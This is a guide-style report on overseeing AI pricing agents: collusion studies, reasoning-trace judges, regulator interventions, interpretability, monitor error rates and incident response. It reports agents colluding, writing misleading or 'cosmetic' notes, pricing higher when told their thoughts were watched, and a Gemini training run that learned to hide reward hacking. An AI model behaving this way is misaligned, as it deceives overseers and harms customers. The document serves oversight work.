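Steering raised the agents' profits from nearly competitive to more than three-quarters of the way to monopoly level, but DeepSeek's estimate of the probability of collusion hardly changed. Across seven judges, the correlation between steering and the estimated probability was 0.025 (p = 0.867). If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least that large about 87% of the time. The slides for *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* conclude that "algorithmic interpretability is not a possible path for regulating these agents".

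That conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment shows. Llama's scores fell at every step as the agents became more collusive, and so did those of another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, from 4.66 to 2.68. The traces therefore changed along with the prices, but these two judges' scores moved in the wrong direction. The pooled correlation between steering and scores across all seven judges (−0.277, p = 0.054) hides this because some of the other judges' scores barely moved.

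A retailer can't correct for this by reversing Llama's scores, because the pattern comes from one small model with altered internals and may not hold for another. But before relying on a judge, the retailer can test it on traces from simulated runs already known to be collusive or competitive. A judge fails the test if it scores the competitive runs higher than the collusive ones.

The question the judge is asked may also matter. When the researchers asked whether a trace pointed towards a higher price, the answers did follow the steering (correlation 0.771, p = 0.042). But the estimated probability rose only from about 50% to 54%, and with this many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

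The experiment also doesn't show how often traces mislead in ordinary use. Steering acts directly on the model's internal state, so it can change the price without changing what the model writes about it. This would happen to the retailer's agent only if its supplier had tampered with the model. The judges also saw only the traces, not the prices. Each average in the table covers about 12,000 traces, typically thousands of words long, and people only spot-checked the judges' work. A careful human reader who could see the price history might have done better or worse.

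The judges did detect when an agent had been told to collude. An explicit instruction raised the DeepSeek judge's average score from 3.42 to 6.35. But the retailer could find such an instruction more easily by reading the ones the agent was given.

### When the trace is accurate and the price is still high

*Faithful yet Collusive* tests whether a trace correctly reports what influenced the price. A separate model listed the causes and effects that an agent mentioned in its traces, such as the rival's price affecting its own. Statistical tests on the 300 rounds then looked for the influences that actually showed up in its behaviour. The accuracy score is 1 if the two lists match completely. These are some of the results with two sellers:

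| Model | Profit index | Accuracy of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.678 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.937 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.861 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | 0.672 |

Trace accuracy had no clear relationship with profit across the nine models (rank correlation −0.30, p = 0.43), though nine is too few to rule one out. GPT-5 had the most accurate traces, yet its agents earned more than half of the extra profit available from full collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1 8B had almost equally inaccurate traces, but one came close to the monopoly profit and the other earned far less than it would have under competition.

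An accurate trace can therefore be of little use to the retailer. An agent could truthfully write "I considered the rival's price" whether it undercuts the rival or follows the rival's price up to $50. The retailer needs to know how the agent expected the rival to respond.

The researchers also compared each agent's stated attitude with its pricing, but their measure of pricing is crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is noticeably higher than the rival's previous price, so two kettle sellers that both stayed at $50 would count as neutral.

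### Testing what the agent says

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how sellers would react to each other, which prices alone can't show. If an agent's reasoning trace contains a claim about these reactions, the retailer can test it as a prediction.

Suppose the agent writes that it is keeping the kettle at $50 because the rival would match any cut. The retailer can take the saved query for that decision, add that the rival has fixed its price at $50 for the next month, and run it again 30 times without applying the results. If the stated reason drove the decision, the agent should now choose a price close to $42.50. If it still chooses $50, the trace probably left out the real reason.

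The retailer can also change the rival's latest price in the saved query from $50 to $42.50. The most profitable price for that week would then be about $40.63. An agent that drops to $35 is giving up profit that week, perhaps to punish the rival. Repeating this test 30 times for each of ten decisions takes only 300 queries.

*Faithful yet Collusive* suggests this kind of test, but warns that an agent that detects it might adapt its reasoning. The added sentence could also affect the price simply by drawing attention to the rival, so the retailer should try several wordings, including one that mentions the rival without fixing its price.

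A rerun is informative only if it reproduces the original conditions. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the sampling settings, the instructions, the information the agent received, its memory, the price it recommended, and any human override. If the retailer saved the query but not the agent's notes, it could not reproduce those conditions.

### Whether stepping in corrects the agent

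A retailer that finds a suspicious price can monitor the agent, ask it to reconsider, or reject the price. Anto and Vazquez's 2026 conference paper, *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared these responses in a repeated market with two sellers, where a simulated regulator logged the agents' behaviour, requested one revision or vetoed the price. The best response depended on the model.

| Model | What happened to prices | How the agent's notes treated the regulator's cap |
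|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought them to the competitive benchmark | As its own discovery about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | A revision pushed them past the benchmark | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | They stayed too high under every intervention | As a wall to stay just below |

Anto and Vazquez report coefficients of −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for the revision on an index of how far prices exceed the competitive level. Both interventions lowered prices, and the veto lowered them more, but a retailer can't convert these figures into dollars. The ranking of the interventions reversed between models, so the retailer needs to know what works on the model it uses.

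These differences matter in the kettle example. If the retailer vetoes every price above $45, one agent may settle just under the cap at $44.99, while another may overshoot, price below the competitive level and lose the retailer money. The retailer also has to estimate the benchmark, which was known in the laboratory.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the best result, but its notes would mislead later readers. A new pricing manager might remove the veto, believing the agent had learned from customers that a lower price worked. The retailer should keep its own record of every rejected price. It could also simulate the agent without the veto to see whether the high price returns.

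The researchers also compared each agent's private notes, its public justification and a structured flag, which is a fixed field where the agent discloses its own conduct. Some agents put strategic content in their notes but left it out of the justification, which Anto and Vazquez call "cosmetic compliance". In other cases, even the notes didn't reveal the strategy. The flag was the cleanest source, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent understood the rule.

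A yes-or-no flag is still useful because software can count the answers. For every price it sets, the retailer's agent could answer the question "Does this price depend on the rival keeping its own price up?" If the share of yes answers jumped from 2% to 30% in a week, staff would know which prices to examine. A long run of no answers would prove very little, since the flag is also the model's own report about itself.

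Telling an agent that someone reads its thoughts can backfire. Riemer and colleagues gave agents instructions that hinted at cooperation with the competitor, and the profit index averaged 0.323. When they added that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts, the index rose to 0.621. The judge's average score for the traces hardly changed (3.82 and 3.86).

They also had another copy of the model impose fines on sellers for anticompetitive behaviour. With two sellers, the profit index fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.393. With three, it rose from 0.154 to 0.308. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the fines may not have affected the index, though they took about 3% to 4% of the sellers' profits.

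Changing the data an agent receives may work better than correcting its prices one at a time. In a market simulated by Bichler and colleagues, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when copies of an agent competed under one set-up and 95% under others. The researchers suggest that online platforms could give agents delayed or summarised market data instead of rivals' full price histories. A retailer can do this itself, for example by showing its agent only last week's average price for similar kettles.

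### Why a cleaner trace may be worse

Google's experience with its Gemini models suggests that a manager who removes a worrying sentence from an agent's trace can hide the problem. The evidence comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

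Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty taught the model not to mention it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The affected run wasn't part of any model Google released.

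These figures also show that traces can still be worth reading after such a mistake. Although missing more than a third of the shortcuts is a serious weakness, a reader who caught every mention would still have found about 64% of them at the end of the run, down from about 89% at the start.

The retailer doesn't train its model, but it can create a similar problem if it judges instructions by how the resulting traces read. Suppose a trace contains "hold at $50, the rival will follow", and the manager adds an instruction not to discuss rivals' reactions. The sentence will probably disappear, but the price may stay the same. The manager would do better to change the agent's limits or the information it receives, and not restrict what it writes in the trace. A retailer that pays a vendor to train a custom agent should ask whether the training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself.

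### What interpretability could add

Prices and traces don't show why the agent keeps the kettle at $50, but interpretability could help explain it. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained on examples to recognise a pattern in a model's internal state. If researchers could build a reliable probe for whether the agent expects the rival to match a price cut, the retailer could run it on every decision, including those where the rival doesn't appear in the trace.

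The steering experiment is some evidence that this is possible. Riemer and colleagues reject interpretability as a way to regulate these agents, but they found a direction in the model's internals that strongly affected how it competed. Steering the agents toward competition brought the average price to $1.494, about two cents above the benchmark. The same example decisions also worked on larger models from another family, including Qwen3-32B, whose agents charged $1.486.

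It is less clear how much one retailer could achieve by steering only its own agent. Steering one of two sellers still had a strong effect on average profits (correlation 0.925, p = 0.003), but steering one of three had no clear effect (0.488, p = 0.266). The vector also transferred imperfectly to a more expensive product. The researchers built it using a $1 product. When they applied it to both sellers of a $10 product, it was still linked to profits, but its link to prices was no longer statistically clear.

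These methods require access to the model's internal state while it runs, and steering also requires the ability to change that state. A retailer that buys the model as a service has neither, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and returns only text. The developer has commercial reasons to keep the internal state private, since it could help a competitor copy the model.

A retailer could get this access by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but few kettle sellers have suitable computers or staff who can build and check probes. More realistically, the developer could run a probe and send its customers the result with each reply, or an outside auditor could examine the model under a confidentiality agreement. The retailer would then have to trust a score it couldn't check by examining the model itself, so it should ask how often the probe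 was right on agents already known to collude or compete.

Current methods can find patterns associated with a behaviour and sometimes change the behaviour, but they can't reliably explain a particular price. One newer method is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal state. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an August 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues, which found that these oracles did significantly worse without a safe version of the model to start from. The study tested a worst case, in which the unwanted behaviour was already fully developed. It is not yet known whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model could audit a later one. The need for a safe version is a particular problem for pricing, because a model may have picked up its tendency to avoid price wars from ordinary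 text, so there may be no version known to be free of it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that nobody can verify whether executives who keep prices high are reasoning strategically or following learned habits, and that competition authorities judge their conduct instead. Similarly, a retailer that can't justify a price its agent set can lower it without first finding out how the agent reasoned.

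## Building a monitoring programme: staff, error rates and response

Someone has to notice that a price is too high before the retailer can lower it. The number of staff needed depends on figures the retailer would have to measure for itself. The figures below are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 20,000 |
| Time to review an ordinary decision | 30 seconds |
| Faulty decisions | 0.1%, or 20 a day |
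| Faults the automatic monitor catches | 90% |
| Sound decisions it wrongly flags | 1% |
| Time to check an alert | 5 minutes |

A faulty decision here, such as a price based on a misread web page, is one that a reviewer could recognise as wrong without looking at other decisions.

### How many people it takes

Reviewing every decision would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. One person can review a random 2% sample (400 decisions) in three hours and 20 minutes, but the chance that the sample includes any of the day's 20 faults is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three.

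An automatic monitor is software that checks each decision and raises an alert if something looks wrong. At these error rates, it would flag 18 of the 20 faults and about 200 sound decisions. Checking the 218 alerts would take 18 hours, slightly more than two people can do in a working day.

The result depends heavily on how common faults are, which the retailer doesn't know when it starts.

| Faulty decisions | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Hours to check them | Chance that a 2% sample includes a fault |
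|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (200 a day) | 378 | 180 | 32 | 98% |
| 0.1% (20 a day) | 218 | 18 | 18 | 33% |
| 0.01% (2 a day) | 202 | About 2 | 17 | 4% |

If the agent improves from 20 faults a day to two, the reviewers save little more than an hour, because nearly all their work is false alarms. The share of alerts that are real also falls from one in 12 to about one in 110. A vendor's claim that "half our alerts are real" therefore means little. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that this share depends on how common faults are, and that test sets contain far more faults than real use does. The retailer should ask the vendor for two separate figures, the share of faults caught and the share of sound decisions flagged.

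The number of reviewers limits how sensitive the monitor can be. One person can check 96 alerts in eight hours. If 18 are real, that leaves time for 78 false ones, so the monitor may flag no more than about 0.4% of sound decisions.

The random sample is still worth keeping because it is the only way to find faults that the monitor misses. In a month it would include about 12 faults, roughly one of which the monitor had not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, supports combining the sample with the monitor's alerts. When AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by checking flags alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review of other cases. For the retailer, checking the alerts and the sample would take about 21.5 hours of staff time a day, or three people.

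### Slow rises with no faulty decision

Suppose the agent raises the kettle's price from $40 to $50 over 12 weeks. At four price changes a day, that is 336 decisions with an average rise of about three cents each. A reviewer who read them all, or a monitor that could detect every faulty decision, might find nothing wrong because no single decision is faulty.

To detect the rise, the retailer has to compare prices with a fixed reference, such as the last price list a person approved, adjusted for changes in cost. At 2% a week, the kettle's price would be more than 5% above the reference in the third week. A comparison with the previous week's price would show a 2% rise every time and never raise an alert.

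Only a named person should be able to reset the reference, or it will gradually come to include the price rise. The comparison also can't detect a price that was already too high when that person approved the list. It will flag some innocent rises, such as higher heater prices in winter, so someone must check costs, demand and rivals' prices after each alert. Spending half an hour a month on each of its 50 bestsellers would add 25 hours to the retailer's monthly work. Reviewers would need to understand pricing, and could use the method of the price-based audits described earlier.

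### Published error rates for monitors

Some of the most detailed figures come from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks riskier actions by the company's coding agent before they happen. A fast first filter errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews only the actions it flags. As an illustration, the next table applies the two sets of error rates to the retailer's 20,000 decisions.

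| Monitor | Sound actions wrongly flagged | Faulty actions missed | Retailer's alerts a day | Hours to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1,717 | 143 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 97 | 8 |

The second check saves 135 hours of work a day and lets about two more faults through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A pricing monitor could easily make a similar mistake, because the retailer has authorised the agent to set prices.

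Results elsewhere are often worse. The website BestHub gives a second-hand account of a stress test in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It reports that the same monitor missed 81% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 19.8% of sound ones. The test used deliberately difficult scenarios, and the account is weak evidence, but the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason not to rely on either figure. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a monitor caught 84% of failing runs on one set of tasks, with false alarms on about 9% of successful runs. On two other sets, it always caught less than a third of failing runs, and 25 of the 48 monitors raised no alerts.

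The type of fault matters too. A purchasing agent might report that it has placed an order when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for such false reports. A small statistical program that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of them, though half its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge found only 13% when flagging the same share of runs.

Giving a monitor more to read can make it worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers wrongly flagged 39% of sound work when they saw no record of how it was done, and 60% when they saw a detailed one. The detailed record also reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero. In a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the detailed record was worth using only if a miss cost at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. With one fault in every 1,000 decisions, as the retailer assumes, a miss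 would have to cost about 15,000 times as much.

A monitor can do worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that stopped an agent when it detected signs of error. In one set of tests, it stopped 186 tasks, 100 of which the agent would have got wrong. Stopping the same number at random would have caught about 130 such tasks.

The retailer also has to check that its monitor is running, because a log with no alerts looks the same whether nothing has gone wrong or the monitor is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and their logging for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The retailer could send the monitor one obviously bad price every morning, without publishing it, and investigate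 if no alert arrives.

### How well people check an agent's work

A person then has to recognise the real alerts. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research going back to 1948 showing that people become less likely to detect brief signals the longer they keep watch.

One test suggests that people approving an agent's actions miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A retailer's staff might do better, because Anthropic sells the product it was testing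 and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, but the staff would also face far more than 50 requests.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may think harder about decisions large enough for them to have an opinion on. The retailer could therefore have the agent propose a weekly plan, such as "raise small-appliance prices by up to 3%", for a person to approve and software to enforce. Having someone read that plan carefully may be more useful than having them skim 400 prices.

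Reviewers often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had caught it, averaging 10.8 minutes when they found the mistake and 5.8 when they didn't.

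A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without mistakes came in between. These numbers are small, but a retailer still shouldn't expect one bad incident to keep its reviewers alert for months.

Reviewers may also check an agent's work less carefully as they get used to it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of this code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, and their comments on each piece fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure, but they think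 habit explains the pattern better.

Rare faults are harder to catch than common ones, even for a fresh reviewer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of them. Taking a majority vote among several students slightly increased the misses, because most of them tended to be wrong about the same images. About 8% of the retailer's alerts are real, so its reviewers would be looking for something similarly rare. Letting any one reviewer escalate an alert should miss fewer real faults than a majority vote, though it would also let more false alarms through.

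Lenders face the same problem. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. According to the European Commission, the 1,411 participants followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. Expertise only partly protects people from following bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier study in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong answer.

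### Testing and helping the reviewers

Reid and colleagues warn that review can weaken long before a serious failure gets through, so the retailer shouldn't wait for a failure before testing its staff. It can regularly plant bad prices, as suggested earlier, and count how many they catch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that American airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray displays. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents at the leading developers. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them.

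The retailer could plant five faults a day, or 100 a month if its reviewers work 20 days. If the monitor flags 90 and the reviewers recognise 54 of those, the programme catches 54%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At that rate, it would miss about nine of the day's 20 real faults.

Planted faults can also train reviewers. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people classified images, 20% of which showed a cancerous cell. They missed fewer of these when half of the practice images, on which they received feedback, showed one. The retailer could begin each shift with ten practice alerts, five of which point to a fault, and tell reviewers straight away which ones they got wrong.

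Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone re-check long runs of approvals. Fewer alerts may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer every request is less safe than sending only some. This result is a calculation rather than a study of real people, but it fits what *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes. Reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day stopped using them and relied on intuition.

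### What to do after an alert

Suppose an alert shows that the agent raised the kettle's price to $42 at the checkout but left it at $40 on the product page. The amounts are small and within every limit, but customers have paid more than the advertised price. The retailer should respond in roughly this order:

1. **Stop or restrict the agent.** If the fault clearly affects only kettles, the retailer can put kettles back on the approved price list. If nobody is sure, it should stop the agent everywhere.
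2. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone restarts the agent or rewords its instructions, someone should copy its notes, queries, replies and model version, along with the prices customers saw. Automatic deletion should stop too.
3. **Find the scale.** Staff should search every order for the same mismatch, going back to before the first alert.
4. **Correct prices and compensate customers.** If the search finds 1,900 orders with a $2 overcharge, the refunds come to $3,800.
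5. **Tell the developer.** A useful report includes the model version, the time and the exact query. Other customers may have the same fault.
6. **Take legal advice.** A lawyer can say whether the retailer broke consumer law and whether refunds are enough.
7. **Report the incident where the law requires it.** The duty depends on the country, the industry and the type of harm.

If the alert concerns a message to a rival's agent, the retailer should change the order and call a lawyer as soon as it has stopped the agent and saved the records, because leniency from a competition authority can depend on being the first to report. It shouldn't contact the rival to find out what happened. If the agent has kept prices high without any contact with rivals, the retailer may owe no refunds, but it can still lower the prices.

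Stopping an agent often takes longer than noticing a problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. In that time the retailer's agent would make about 2,100 decisions. The retailer can shorten the delay by having software hold any flagged price change until a person has checked it. A false alarm then only delays a price change. Anthropic's coding monitor also stops the agent and calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

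Finding the scale of a problem can be the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and took until August to find an incident from January. A simple program can search all 7.3 million decisions the retailer's agent makes in a year for a checkout price that differs from the price on the page. A fault that only a person can recognise is harder to count. If a 2% sample of one day's decisions contains one such fault, the best estimate for that day is 50, but the true number could be anything from one to about 280.

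The retailer should restart the agent in stages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built a new monitor. The company then resumed most of that training, but kept some of the riskiest parts paused until someone could review them by hand. The retailer could restart with 50 products and add the checkout fault to its regular tests.

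### Keeping records that may become evidence

Every step of this response needs records, which a claimant may later demand. That may tempt a business to keep fewer records, and penalties can also give it an incentive not to look for problems.

If each decision produced 20 kilobytes of text, a year's records would take up about 146 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so storage is not a good reason to keep less. Keeping a complete log does carry legal risk, but it can also protect the retailer, for example by showing that its agent never exchanged messages with a rival. The retailer also needs the log to work out whom to refund.

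Most businesses do better to keep full records for a fixed period, set in advance with a lawyer's advice, and to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint or investigation seems likely. A routine deletion schedule is much easier to defend than one shortened after a customer complained. If the logs contain customers' personal data, privacy law may limit how long a business can keep them.

Unread alerts may be a greater legal risk than the logs. If the monitor flags 218 decisions a day and staff check 50, the retailer accumulates more than 60,000 unread warnings a year, which a court might take as evidence of what it ought to have known. Knight Capital, by comparison, had 97 unread emails. The retailer would do better to set the monitor to raise only as many alerts as staff can check, and to record why it chose that setting.

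Staff should record facts and decisions, such as "price 6% above reference, costs unchanged, lowered to $41". Guesses like "looks like we're colluding" add nothing to the investigation and may be wrong. A lawyer can say which parts of an investigation will stay confidential, since this varies between countries.

### What a small firm can leave out

The cheapest way to reduce monitoring is to have the agent make fewer decisions. If the retailer's agent changed each price once a day instead of four times, it would make 5,000 decisions and trigger about 55 alerts, which one person could check in under five hours.

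A shop that changes the price of each of its 200 products once a day makes 200 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, one person could read them all in an hour and 40 minutes, or let software enforce the limits and read only the changes above 5%. If one decision in 1,000 were faulty, the shop would have a fault about every five days.

Such a shop can reasonably do without a second AI model to monitor the agent, round-the-clock staff and routine reading of reasoning traces. If it has dozens of competitors, it can probably also skip elaborate collusion tests, because high prices are harder to sustain with many sellers.

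A small shop still needs hard limits on prices and spending, a way to stop the agent, saved queries and replies, and one person responsible for all of this. Once a week, that person should compare prices with costs and with the last approved price list. For 200 products, this takes one spreadsheet and perhaps half an hour. A shop that can't spare the time should let the agent suggest prices but have a person set them.
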